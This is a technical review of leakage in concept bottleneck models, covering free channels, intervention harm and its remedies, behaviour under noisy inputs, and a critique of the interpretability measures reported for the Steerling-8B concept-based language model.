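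For those photographs, a list of the five most heavily weighted concepts would look just like the list for any other bird. A user could not tell that the baseline, using the same concepts, had failed to identify the species.

None of this shows that the hybrid is a bad model. It is much better than the baseline for users who want accurate predictions that improve when they correct a concept. But the overlap of 4.31 could easily give too much confidence to users who want to know why it chose a species.

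### Whether the objection can be tested

Espinosa Zarlenga's most general complaint is that critics say leakage makes models less interpretable without giving a testable definition of interpretability. On the field's usual measures (concept accuracy, response to corrections and the task predictor's weights), his hybrid model does about as well as the leak-free baseline or better. He concludes that most interpretability objections to leakage in incomplete settings are unfalsifiable.

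He is right that low leakage doesn't make a model interpretable. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark study, computed the two leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues for four designs. An energy-based model had by far the lowest scores, at 0.0017 for leakage about the task and zero between concepts, while an ordinary bottleneck had 0.0523 and 0.0124. The energy-based model scored so low because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts. A developer who ranked the designs by leakage alone would therefore have picked the one whose concepts explain least. The figures come from a single training run, but the explanation for the low scores doesn't depend on their exact size.

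But some versions of the objection are testable. Debot and Marra published one in October 2025, when they defined representation interpretability and introduced the Sidechannel Independence Score to measure it. They also warned that a model can respond well to corrections while its channel carries a lot of information about the task, as happened in the bird experiments. Schoen and colleagues introduced a measure of irrelevant concepts that provides another test.

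Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments do not include a run with the channel disabled, but the published accuracies allow a rough estimate of the result. If the hybrid without its channel were no more accurate than the leak-free baseline, disabling the channel would change at least 25.7% of the hybrid's predictions, and its Sidechannel Independence Score would be at most 0.74. The hybrid could score higher if its named scores also leak. An experiment could therefore refute the claim that this model is less representation interpretable than the baseline.

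The complaint also applies to benign leakage. The bird experiments don't estimate sufficiency or localisation, and Espinosa Zarlenga says localisation is probably intractable to optimise directly when representations have many dimensions. He relies instead on concept AUC, correction curves and weights, none of which would reveal a channel that duplicates the concepts. He does call for better measures of benign leakage, and asks researchers to test new models at several degrees of incompleteness.

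### Partial explanations and unfamiliar inputs

Espinosa Zarlenga gives two replies to people who think a leak-free model would explain more. First, a partial explanation is still useful. Experts often explain their own judgements only partially, and a radiologist who mentions a bone spur has given useful information even if other features of the X-ray also influenced her. Second, when the concept set is incomplete, a leak-free model offers at best the same partial explanation, with much lower accuracy.

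The first reply seems right, provided users know that the explanation is partial and roughly how much is missing. The second confuses explaining the model's answer with explaining the correct label. In the majority task, suppose the first attribute is present and the second absent. A leak-free model has to guess, and the two attributes account for its answer completely, since it gives the same answer every time it receives them. They don't explain why the correct label is yes or no. A model whose channel carries the third attribute gives the correct label, but it lists the same two attributes whether its answer is yes or no. Its explanation therefore doesn't account for its answer, even though it has more information about the task than the leak-free model.

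Which of these matters more depends on the use. Someone sorting holiday photographs of birds probably wants the extra 26 points. An auditor checking that a diagnosis doesn't depend on which hospital took the X-ray needs to know everything the prediction was based on, and may reasonably prefer the weaker model or no model.

The safety objections that Espinosa Zarlenga sets aside are also relevant to that choice. He argues that learning shortcuts is a general weakness of neural networks, which is fair, but his own earlier paper, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found a problem specific to models with a bypass. It tested concept embedding models on bird photographs with added noise. Even after every concept was corrected, these models were much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, while ordinary bottlenecks were equally accurate on both. In an ordinary bottleneck, a correction replaces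 a score with a constant, so once every concept is corrected, the task predictor receives the same input whether the image is noisy or clean. In a model with a bypass, it still receives extra information from the noisy image.

That work's remedy, MixCEM, reduces the extra information when the model is unsure of its concepts. It multiplies each concept's extra part by one minus the entropy of the predicted probability. A concept predicted at 99% keeps 92% of its extra information, one predicted at 90% keeps 53%, and one predicted at 50% keeps none. This suits noise, which makes concepts harder to recognise. It would help less with a scanner mark that makes the extra information misleading but leaves the bone spurs clear.

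## Corrections that make predictions worse while the free channel stays fixed

When a user corrects a concept in a hybrid model, the free channel keeps the value that the network computed from the input. In ordinary training, the task predictor receives each channel value only with the concept scores that the network produced for the same image. A correction can create a pair that never occurred in training, and the ordinary loss doesn't constrain the predictor's output for it.

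In an extreme case, the channel stores the exclusive-or of the label and the *predicted* concept, which is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. The task predictor takes the exclusive-or of the channel and the concept score, which recovers the label even when the concept score is wrong. Suppose the label is 1 and the bird has a hooked beak, but the concept predictor misses it and gives a score of 0. The channel is then 1, and the task predictor correctly answers 1. If a user corrects the score to 1, the channel stays at 1, so the answer becomes 0, which is wrong. If the concept predictor is wrong for 10% of photographs, correcting all of its mistakes lowers the task predictor's accuracy from 100% to 90%.

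A channel that stored the label itself would have the same training loss as the harmful channel, but no correction could make that model's predictions worse. Ordinary training therefore does not select against the harmful channel.

A linear task predictor can't compute an exclusive-or, but it can still double-count evidence after a correction, which is a milder failure. Suppose a hooked beak should add one point to a species' total. The concept predictor gives the beak a score of only 0.2, and the channel, which comes from the same image, adds the missing 0.8, so the total is right. When a user sets the beak to 1, the channel still adds 0.8, and the beak contributes 1.8 points instead of 1.

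### Harm from some corrections and from all of them

In a preprint from October 2026, Verghese and colleagues call this failure intervention harm. Write R(S) for the average task loss after a user has set the concepts in a group S to their true values, with the channel left alone, and R(∅) for the loss before any correction. The harm from correcting S is

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

and the correction is harmful if η(S) is positive. Endpoint harm is the value when S contains every named concept. Partial harm is the value for any smaller group.

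Partial harm matters more in practice, because a model may have hundreds of concepts and few users will check them all. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports studies in which participants made two or three corrections on average. These corrections often made the concepts more accurate, but the model's task accuracy mostly did not improve and sometimes fell. The exception was a less accurate model in the study with laypeople. Partial harm is only one possible cause.

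A model can have partial harm without endpoint harm. Suppose the channel stores the exclusive-or of the label and two predicted concepts, wing colour and tail colour, and the task predictor outputs the exclusive-or of all three values. In 10% of photographs, the concept predictor mistakes one species for another and gets both colours wrong. Accuracy is 100% before any correction, 90% after a user corrects only the wing colour, and 100% after the user also corrects the tail colour. L_int, the loss that trains a model with every concept corrected, is already at its minimum here, so training on it can't remove the partial harm.

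### Why the conditions for benign leakage are not enough

The argument that leakage can be harmless relied on sufficiency (the channel supplies what the named concepts lack) and localisation (each named score adds as much as its true concept would). Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when a model meets localisation exactly and comes as close to sufficiency as one likes.

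Their construction has one named concept C and one unnamed attribute U, which are independent fair coins. The task is to predict the number Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The concept predictor's output Ĉ is wrong with probability p. The channel stores Z = Ĉ ⊕ U, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. The task predictor recovers U as Ĉ ⊕ Z, and its output is

Ĉ + b(Ĉ ⊕ Z)

Suppose b = 10 and C and U are both 1, so the right answer is 11. The concept predictor misreads C as 0, which makes the channel 0 ⊕ 1 = 1. The output is 0 + 10 × 1 = 10, an error of 1. When the user corrects C to 1, the channel stays at 1, so the task predictor decodes U as 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The output becomes 1 + 10 × 0 = 1, an error of 10.

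The average squared error is p before correction and b²p afterwards, so the harm is (b² − 1)p. With b = 10 and p = 1%, the error rises from 0.01 to 1. The harm grows without bound as b increases.

The conditions do not detect this. The true concept gives one bit of information about Y, and the predicted concept also adds one bit once the channel is known, so localisation holds exactly. The channel falls short of sufficiency by the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability p, which is 0.08 bits at p = 1% and approaches zero as p does.

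Removing even that shortfall would not help. Suppose the channel has a second value that records whether the concept predictor made a mistake. Both conditions then hold exactly, and a task predictor that uses this value is right every time. In the example above, it outputs 11 before the correction. After the correction, the channel still records a mistake, so the task predictor changes a concept that is now correct, also decodes U incorrectly, and outputs 0.

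Whether a correction can make predictions arbitrarily worse depends on the choice of loss. Squared error grows with b, but the share of wrong answers is p both before and after the correction. The theorem shows only that such a model can exist, and L_int would steer training away from this one. A channel that carried U directly would have the same loss as the harmful channel before correction but none afterwards, whereas the harmful channel has a loss of b²p once the concept is correct. The theorem therefore shows that sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee that corrections won't make predictions worse, but it leaves open how well L_int works.

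### Penalising each harmful step

L_int evaluates a model only after the last correction. Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that raises the task loss:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S and i corrected) − ℓ(S corrected))]

Here ℓ is the task loss on one training example, S is a random group of concepts already corrected, and i is the next concept. In the wings and tails example, correcting the wings alone turns a right answer into a wrong one, so the penalty is positive even though L_int is at its minimum. The formula takes the maximum for each example separately, so a gain on one photograph can't cancel a loss on another.

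The number of possible groups doubles with each additional concept, so the method samples five random steps for each batch of training data. Sampling more than five brought little benefit. The penalty can change the channel and the task predictor, but not the concept predictor directly. When Verghese and colleagues removed this restriction in their synthetic study, concept predictions got significantly worse.

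That study used five named concepts and between 2 and 15 unnamed ones, all real numbers. Each of the 64 inputs was a noisy mixture of the concepts, and the label was yes if a weighted sum of the concepts, plus noise, was positive. The researchers trained 10,500 hybrid models, varying how much of the weight fell on the unnamed concepts. Five concepts can be corrected in only 32 combinations and 120 orders, so the researchers tested them all.

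Without either extra loss, 84% of correction paths were harmful. L_int brought endpoint harm below zero, so correcting all five concepts helped on average, but some partial corrections still hurt. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. The monotonic loss alone reduced endpoint harm less than L_int did. At moderate weights, the two losses changed task accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points.

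When the unnamed concepts mattered more to the label, endpoint harm was greater and more paths were harmful, but the largest partial harm was about the same. At least in this setting, incompleteness seems to make harm more common without making the worst partial correction worse.

### How large the harm was on real photographs

For the bird study, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from the dataset's 312 attributes. The sets varied in how much they revealed about the species, but even the best left about 60% of the uncertainty unexplained. For each set, they trained three hybrid models on CLIP embeddings, with a channel of 32 numbers and a linear task predictor. One model had neither extra loss, one had L_int, and one had both. Fifty concepts can be corrected in too many orders to test them all, so every model was tested on the same 512 random orders.

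The model with neither loss had an average endpoint harm of 0.0198. L_int lowered this to −0.0019, but 91.2% of its paths still included a harmful partial correction. Adding the monotonic loss cut that share to 51.4%. It also reduced the largest partial harm, averaged over the 80 sets, from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before any correction was 77.9% with neither loss, 78.2% with L_int and 78.1% with both.

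The share of harmful paths makes the problem look worse than it was, because a path counted as harmful if the average loss at any of its 49 intermediate points exceeded the starting loss by more than 0.00000001. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct species, averaged over photographs. If every photograph were affected equally, a harm of 0.0054 would lower a probability of 60% to 59.7%, and a harm of 0.0198 would lower it to 58.8%. However, the effect on some photographs could be larger than the average, and a user correcting one prediction would care about the effect on that photograph.

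The models trained with L_int avoided endpoint harm but hardly benefited from corrections. An endpoint harm of −0.0019 means that supplying the true values of all 50 concepts would raise a 60% probability only to 60.1%. This suggests that the models got most of the information they needed from the channel.

Label noise is one likely reason. The study used each photograph's own attribute labels, without a majority vote within species, so some of the "corrections" were probably wrong. Zabounidis and colleagues found that their unpenalised model also made little use of such noisy labels. Noise could explain some of the harm as well as the small gains.

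A low harm score therefore doesn't show that a model is correctable. A task predictor that ignores the named concepts has zero harm for every group of corrections and a monotonic loss of zero. Training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights on the concepts, and L_int doesn't prevent this if the channel already carries the label. A developer who reports harm should also report how much accuracy rises when users correct mistakes.

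Less complete concept sets were also modestly associated with more harm on the bird data. When incompleteness was one standard deviation higher, the three measures of harm were 0.08 to 0.19 standard deviations higher across all three kinds of training.

Even without a free channel, corrections can do more damage than this when they overwrite leaked information in the named scores. This probably explains a result in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, where the accuracy of an ordinary joint bottleneck with 9 of 85 animal concepts fell from 76.3% to 69.6% after a simulated user corrected every concept.

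### Letting a correction update the channel

Another remedy is to change the channel whenever a user changes a concept. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, a second preprint from October 2026, does this by treating the concepts and the channel as parts of one joint normal distribution. For each input, the network predicts a mean logit for every concept (μ_c) and every channel variable (μ_r), along with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the logits vary together. If a user sets the concept logits to z_c, the standard rule for conditioning a normal distribution gives the channel a new mean and covariance:

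new mean = μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

new covariance = Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr

The subscripts denote blocks of the matrix, so Σ_rc holds the covariances between channel variables and concepts. When a user corrects only some of the concepts, the same rule also updates the others.

Suppose there is one concept and one channel variable. Their mean logits are −1 and −0.5, each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. A user corrects the concept to "yes", which sets its logit to the 95th percentile of its training values, as in Koh and colleagues' logit models. Suppose that value is 2. The concept's logit rises by 3, so the channel's mean logit rises by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, from −0.5 to 1. At the mean, the probability that the channel variable is 1 rises from 38% to 73%. The channel's variance falls to 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. If the covariance were zero, the correction would not change the channel.

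The model then draws yes/no values for the channel and passes them, along with the corrected concepts, to a linear task predictor. Its training also includes L_int, calculated with the updated channel.

Updating the channel could in principle repair the exclusive-or example, but then no correction would ever change the answer. In that example, the channel equals the predicted concept when the label is no, so the two should rise and fall together, and they should move in opposite directions when the label is yes. Because the covariance depends on the input, the model could learn both patterns, and the sign of the covariance would then encode the label. Flipping the concept would also flip the channel, which would leave the right answer in place.

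The preprint compares the design with four others on the bird and animal photographs. The stochastic bottleneck in the table uses the same kind of joint distribution for the concepts but has no free channel.

| Accuracy before any correction | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
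| Hard bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic model, without L_int | 70.9% | 64.4% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic model, with L_int | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

When the concept list was short, the channel recovered the accuracy that the two bottleneck models without a channel had lost. The model with the channel also responded to corrections. With all 22 bird concepts corrected, its accuracy passed 90%, while a linear classifier given only those true concepts reached 84.9%. The model also outperformed the concept embedding model when the simulated user corrected only a few concepts, which is the more realistic case.

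These results are better evidence for L_int than for updating the channel. With 500 channel variables and no L_int, accuracy barely changed as the user corrected concepts, even though each correction could update the channel. With L_int, the model responded to corrections about as well with 500 variables as with 20. The preprint does not compare this model with one that also uses L_int but keeps its channel fixed during corrections, so how much the update contributes is unknown. It also does not measure intervention harm.

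An update can also spread errors. On the animal photographs, the first few corrections slightly lowered the average AUC of the concept predictions before later ones raised it. The stochastic bottleneck had the same problem with the full list of 85 concepts. A correction to "stripes" may move the model's estimate of another concept in the wrong direction, and the same could happen to the channel, which has no labels to check it against.

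The update also depends on the covariance between a concept and a channel variable within a single photograph, which describes how the model's remaining uncertainty about the two is linked. The model may not learn this covariance even when their mean logits rise and fall together across photographs, as they might if hooked beaks and the channel variable were both common among hawks and rare among ducks. If the covariance within a photograph is close to zero, correcting the concept leaves the channel nearly fixed.

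### When the input is unlike the training data

In the cases so far, the channel's value was familiar, and the correction made its combination with the concepts unfamiliar. If the input differs from the training data, the channel's value may be unfamiliar too, and correcting the concepts won't replace it. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* names this problem and tests for it by adding black and white specks to test photographs, then correcting the concepts in a random order. The table shows the results for the 22-concept bird task.

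| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 56.5% | 79.6% | 5.4% | 79.6% |
| Hybrid model | 72.1% | 87.5% | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| Post-hoc model with a residual | 70.7% | 77.2% | 4.8% | 18.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 74.4% | 92.1% | 6.8% | 44.6% |
| MixCEM | 74.6% | 96.6% | 11.6% | 90.4% |

Corrections did raise accuracy on the noisy images, so they weren't harmful in the sense of η(S), but they raised it far less than they should have. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* proposes a standard called "bounded intervenability", which requires a model, after any set of corrections, to be at least as accurate as the best classifier that receives only the corrected concepts. The paper's approximation to that classifier reached 87.6% with all 22 concepts, 63 points above the hybrid model on noisy photographs.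 A user who had corrected every concept on such a photograph would get a much more accurate prediction by discarding the channel and giving the concepts to a separate classifier. The standard is demanding, since even the ordinary bottleneck fell eight points short of it.

A complete concept list protects some designs against noise more than others. With all 112 bird concepts corrected, the hybrid model classified 98.1% of clean images and 93.3% of noisy ones correctly. The concept embedding model also did well on the birds, but with all 85 animal concepts corrected, its accuracy fell from 98.9% on clean images to 44.8% on noisy ones.

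MixCEM, the paper's remedy, reduces each concept's extra information when the concept prediction is uncertain. It also learns a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept, both the same for every input, that it can still use when the extra information is reduced. Part of the training loss measures how well the model predicts the label from these shared vectors alone, given the true concepts. When the model suppresses the extra information, a correction inserts a constant, as it does in an ordinary bottleneck.

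MixCEM also gave some protection against misleading clues that leave the concepts easy to recognise. In TravelingBirds, a version of the bird dataset, the background is correlated with the species during training but not in the final test. With an incomplete concept list and every concept corrected, MixCEM beat a concept embedding model trained with corrections by more than ten points. The paper suggests that the shared vectors help because they can't carry information about the background. MixCEM may still fail if an image is too degraded for an expert to recognise and correct its concepts.

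The form of the task predictor matters too. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) cites a second study that found the same weakness in models with a bypass, then tests models on noisy inputs in tasks where the true rule linking concepts to the answer is known. Models whose task predictors matched the form of that rule recovered their performance once they received the true concepts, but for most real tasks, including the bird and knee tasks, the rule is unknown.

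## Free channels in concept-based language models

A language model needs a free channel because it has to choose every token (a word or part of a word), and a list of topics doesn't determine most of those choices. An image classifier may not need one if its concept list is good enough.

### Why topics cannot fix the next word

Steerling-8B is an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents it as the first model whose every token a user can trace to the prompt, to understandable concepts and to training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes how the company built it. Guide Labs cut the training text into chunks of about 150 tokens (256 for mathematics and code) and used a separate model to label each chunk with concepts from a library of 33,732.

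One sample chunk retells a Pokémon episode and has tags such as "anime", "storytelling" and "fishing-techniques", which apply to the whole chunk. A task predictor that received only the true labels would have to give the same probabilities at every position, whether the next word was "Magikarp" or "the". It could learn which words are common in fishing stories, but not how to order them. The concept set is incomplete because the surrounding text adds a great deal of information about the next token even when the concepts are known, and adding more topics would not change this.

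Classifying text without a free channel is easier. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built such classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. One uses 248 concepts and a sparse linear layer to decide whether a Yelp review is positive. Its accuracy is 98.1%, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary network.

Some of that accuracy probably comes from leakage. To make training targets for the concepts, Sun and colleagues measure how similar each text is to each concept's name, then set the target to zero for every concept that ChatGPT proposed for a class other than the text's own. For example, if "tasty food" is on the list for positive reviews, its target is zero even for a negative review that praises the dessert. The concept predictor therefore learns to predict the review's overall sentiment instead of whether it praises the food. Zeroing these targets raised accuracy on Yelp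 from 93.1% to 98.1%, and by 3.6 points on average over four datasets.

### Right angles and adversarial detectors

Ismail and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck generative models in 2024. These models map the input to named concepts and an unsupervised "unknown" part, and generate from both. They add an orthogonality loss to the usual concept and generation losses, which pushes the vector for the unknown part to be at right angles to the vector for the named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses the same three losses to try to keep the unknown part from being a mere transformation of the known concepts.

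Making the known and unknown vectors orthogonal does not keep the concept out of the unknown vector. Let a concept c be +1 or −1, and suppose the known vector is (c, 0) and the unknown vector is (0, c). Their dot product is always zero, so the orthogonality loss is at its minimum, yet the unknown vector is the known vector rotated by 90 degrees and still encodes the concept exactly. A covariance penalty would penalize this copy, because the second coordinate of the unknown vector varies with the first coordinate of the known vector.

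*The Illusion of Control* (2026), a study of text generation with concept bottlenecks, uses a related loss that penalises the squared cosine between the vectors of different concepts. According to the appendix, this loss is always zero in the study's design, so it cannot affect training.

For generation, Sun and colleagues put a layer of unsupervised units beside the named ones and train it adversarially. A detector is trained to recover the named concepts from the unsupervised units, while the units are trained to prevent this. This method targets information instead of angles but, as with the mutual-information penalty, the quality of the helper network limits how well it works.

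Even if removal were perfect, the unsupervised units would still determine most of the text. Madsen and colleagues point out that this design's concepts for a news dataset are categories such as sport and business. Knowing that a story is about sport helps little in choosing its next word, so nearly all the other information has to come through the unsupervised units.

### An exact split of every output score

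Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in blocks of 64 masked tokens. For each position, the network computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model passes h straight to its output layer, which multiplies it by a set of weights W_y for each token y in the vocabulary. The result is that token's logit. Guide Labs inserts a concept module before the output layer, which writes the hidden state as a sum:

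h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, is the sum of the learned vectors of the named concepts, each weighted by the probability that the concept is present. The unknown part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 concepts that have no labels. The residual, ε, is what remains, h − k̂ − û. Both û and ε are unlabelled paths from the input to the output, so together they form the free channel.

Because the output layer is linear, each logit splits the same way:

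logit of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

A user can read off how much each part, and each concept, adds to any token's logit. Deleting one concept's term while holding the others fixed changes the logit by exactly that concept's contribution. Methods that analyse a finished model from outside usually have to estimate such effects.

But as with the residual in post-hoc models, the split is exact whatever the concept vectors are, because ε is defined as the remainder. Even a random vector v would split h exactly, into v + (h − v). Exactness therefore puts no limit on the information in any of the three parts. Because the parts always sum to the original hidden state, the concept module could mispredict every concept in a passage without changing the output.

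Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* objects to probes, which are classifiers trained to read a concept from a network's internal state, because they can detect information that the model does not use. Steerling-8B's concept predictor also reads the internal state, h, and training determines whether the output layer depends on what the predictor finds.

Training does encourage this. Dropout, at 10% in pretraining and 30% afterwards, discourages the model from relying on the residual. Early in training, teacher forcing often replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones.

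Madsen and colleagues tested teacher forcing with models of about 1.5 billion parameters. One run kept using true concepts half the time, and the other phased them out. The two runs' validation losses and benchmark scores overlapped throughout. A separate language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept's vector promotes match the concept's name. The rating reached about 3.7 in the first run and stalled near 2.6 in the second. The two models were equally capable, but their named concepts meant different things, so the problem of two solutions with the same loss also occurs in language models.

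The labels also leave room for leakage through the named scores. Since they cover whole chunks, the concept loss uses the probability that a concept appears on at least one masked token in the chunk:

1 − Π(1 − kₜ)

where kₜ is the concept's score at token t. With three masked tokens, scores of 0.9, 0 and 0 give 0.9, and so do three scores of 0.54. The concept loss is the same for both patterns, so the language-modelling loss is free to use the pattern for anything that helps predict words. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge the general risk, giving the example of a variable named "sports" that also encodes gender.

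### What "concept contribution" counts

To measure how much of a prediction comes from the concept module, Madsen and colleagues define concept contribution as

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

averaged over predictions on held-out text. The table gives Guide Labs' own measurements at three stages of training. Mid-training is a shorter run on selected data that follows pretraining.

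| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Residual's share | 0.149 | 0.124 | 0.107 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Match between concept vectors and names (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The measure adds the known and unknown parts together, so it could be 0.876 whether the named concepts contribute most of the total or almost none of it. It can also rise when the named concepts contribute no more than before, because one of the training losses trains û to reproduce everything in h that the true concepts don't account for. This moves information from the residual to the unknown part.

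An ablation shows how easily this happens. To save parameters, Guide Labs builds all 101,196 unknown (unlabelled) vectors from 256 shared directions. When Madsen and colleagues gave a smaller model a full-sized set of unknown vectors instead, concept contribution rose from about 0.80 to about 0.90, but benchmark scores and the match between concept vectors and names stayed the same.

The residual can determine which word the model predicts even when concept contribution is high. Suppose the known and unknown parts together add 9 to the logits of both "cat" and "dog", while the residual adds 1 to "cat" and nothing to "dog". Concept contribution is 90% for "cat" and 100% for "dog", but "cat" has the higher logit only because of the residual. The Sidechannel Independence Score is designed to detect this kind of dependence on the residual.

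The other measures need care as well. The independence loss is based on the covariance between k̂ and û, which makes it stricter than an orthogonality loss but still blind to nonlinear dependence. It also depends on scale: halving û would cut it by three quarters without changing what û encodes. After instruction tuning it rose by 85%. (Madsen and colleagues call this a decrease in their text, but they interpret it as more overlap, which fits the number in their table.)

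Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is low largely because it is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. If chunks have ten labels on average, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0027.

### Whether the residual shrinks with scale

Madsen and colleagues report that all their interpretability measures improve as models grow. They trained smaller versions, with up to five billion parameters, at four compute budgets spanning a 31-fold range. Concept contribution rose with compute in both diffusion and ordinary left-to-right models.

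How far the non-residual share will rise depends on which curve is fitted. For diffusion models, a curve based on compute alone approaches 1, which would mean that the residual eventually disappears. It explains 50% of the variation between models and predicted 0.915 for Steerling-8B, whose actual value was 0.876. A second curve, which treats the number of parameters and the amount of training text separately, explains 88% of the variation and predicted 0.844. It levels off at 0.864, which would leave the residual with about 14% of the total however large the model gets. Neither extrapolation is secure, because Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of the four budgets.

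The two curves also differ in their predictions of Steerling-8B's independence loss: the first predicted 2.16 and the second 0.62. The actual value was 1.55. Madsen and colleagues describe this as better than predicted, but that is true only for the first curve, which fits the smaller models less well than the second.

### What happened without the residual

Guide Labs' own ablation makes two of its descriptions hard to accept. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a module that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", and on the page for its software package, the company calls ε a small correction term.

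Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters both with and without the residual. Without the residual, concept contribution is 1.0 by construction, which they note does not indicate a better decomposition. Validation loss was higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible of four continuations, was about 0.31, compared with 0.36 with the residual. Guessing gives 0.25, so removing the residual cut the margin over chance by nearly half. They kept the residual, partly because they could not tell how the performance gap would grow at larger scale.

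The drop was this large partly because the unknown part, û, was compressed to 256 shared directions and could not carry everything the residual had carried. A full-sized unknown part might have made the residual unnecessary while keeping benchmark scores good. Concept contribution would then be 1.0, but readers would understand no better why the model chose a word.

The ablation also compares two separately trained models, so it shows what this design needs to perform well, not how often the finished Steerling-8B relies on its residual. A tester could measure that reliance by deleting ε at test time and counting the tokens that change.

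### Do unknown concepts explain anything?

Under Madsen and colleagues' definition, a model is inherently interpretable only if, among other conditions, people find the descriptions of its variables accurate and those variables together account for a stated share of each prediction. An unknown concept that nobody has described fails the first condition, so its contribution should not count towards the second. By that standard, the relevant share comes from named concepts and any unknown concepts that someone has since named and checked.

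In a study by Guide Labs, people rated from 1 to 5 how well candidate names fitted lists of words typical of a concept. The library's names, which a language model had written, averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of similar concepts, included as distractors. This is good evidence that the library's names suit the word lists, but the study did not test whether the model's scores for a concept match its name.

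Unknown concepts get their names after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of recognisable ones, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters. These are useful, and some could be added to the list of named concepts. They also show how much the original library, which consists mostly of topics, left out.

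However, Guide Labs criticises sparse autoencoders for relying on features named after training. Sparse autoencoders break a finished model's hidden states into many features for people to interpret. Madsen and colleagues object that these features can differ between training runs and need not play any part in the model's computation. Unknown concepts do play a part, because their vectors are terms in the model's sum. But they may well differ between runs, because no labels tie them to particular meanings. The 101,196 vectors are also built from 256 directions, so many must overlap heavily, and a name that suits one unknown concept may suit many others equally well.

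### What steering shows about named concepts

Guide Labs' main evidence that the concepts affect the model's output comes from steering. To steer towards a concept, a user adds its vector to the hidden state at every masked position, in all layers from a chosen one onward. Madsen and colleagues tested this with 72 randomly chosen concepts. Another language model gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either average is low.

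| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering the model by injecting a concept's vector brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the text read worse. For about a third of the concepts, the concept's own score stayed near zero no matter how strongly the researchers steered. They attribute both problems to the lack of such injections in pretraining, so they added short steering phases to mid-training. One loss in these phases rewards a high score for the injected concept, and another rewards words typical of it.

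These results show that users can push the text towards a concept, which is valuable in itself, but they are weak evidence that named concepts drive ordinary predictions. The injected vector enters the hidden state before the concept module, and the three parts always add up to the whole hidden state, so the push can reach the output through û or ε even if the named score does not move. In the mid-trained model the named score does move, but a loss trained it to respond to injections.

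Suppression is even less informative. Guide Labs injects the concept's vector in reverse and also lowers the logits of tokens that the vector favours. Subtracting the concept's contribution from the logits instead promoted unrelated tokens, such as "breakpoints" when the suppressed concept was "academic and commercial publishing". Lowering the logits of publishing words will reduce talk of publishing in any model, including one that ignores its named concepts.

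*Steerling-8B*, a forum post from outside the company, raises a similar worry. It argues that training a model's internal scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable while the listed concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Taken literally, this is too strong, since each named concept adds a term to the logit. But that term can still make no difference to which token has the highest logit.

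A more direct test would keep the prompt, û and ε fixed and replace k̂ with its value from an unrelated passage. If the chosen tokens rarely changed, the named concepts would have little effect on the output. The reverse swap, which replaces û and ε and keeps k̂, should change most tokens in any model of this kind, because topics do not determine word order. Guide Labs has released the code for running the model, so outsiders could try both swaps. The release does not include training code, so repeating the residual ablation would take much more work.
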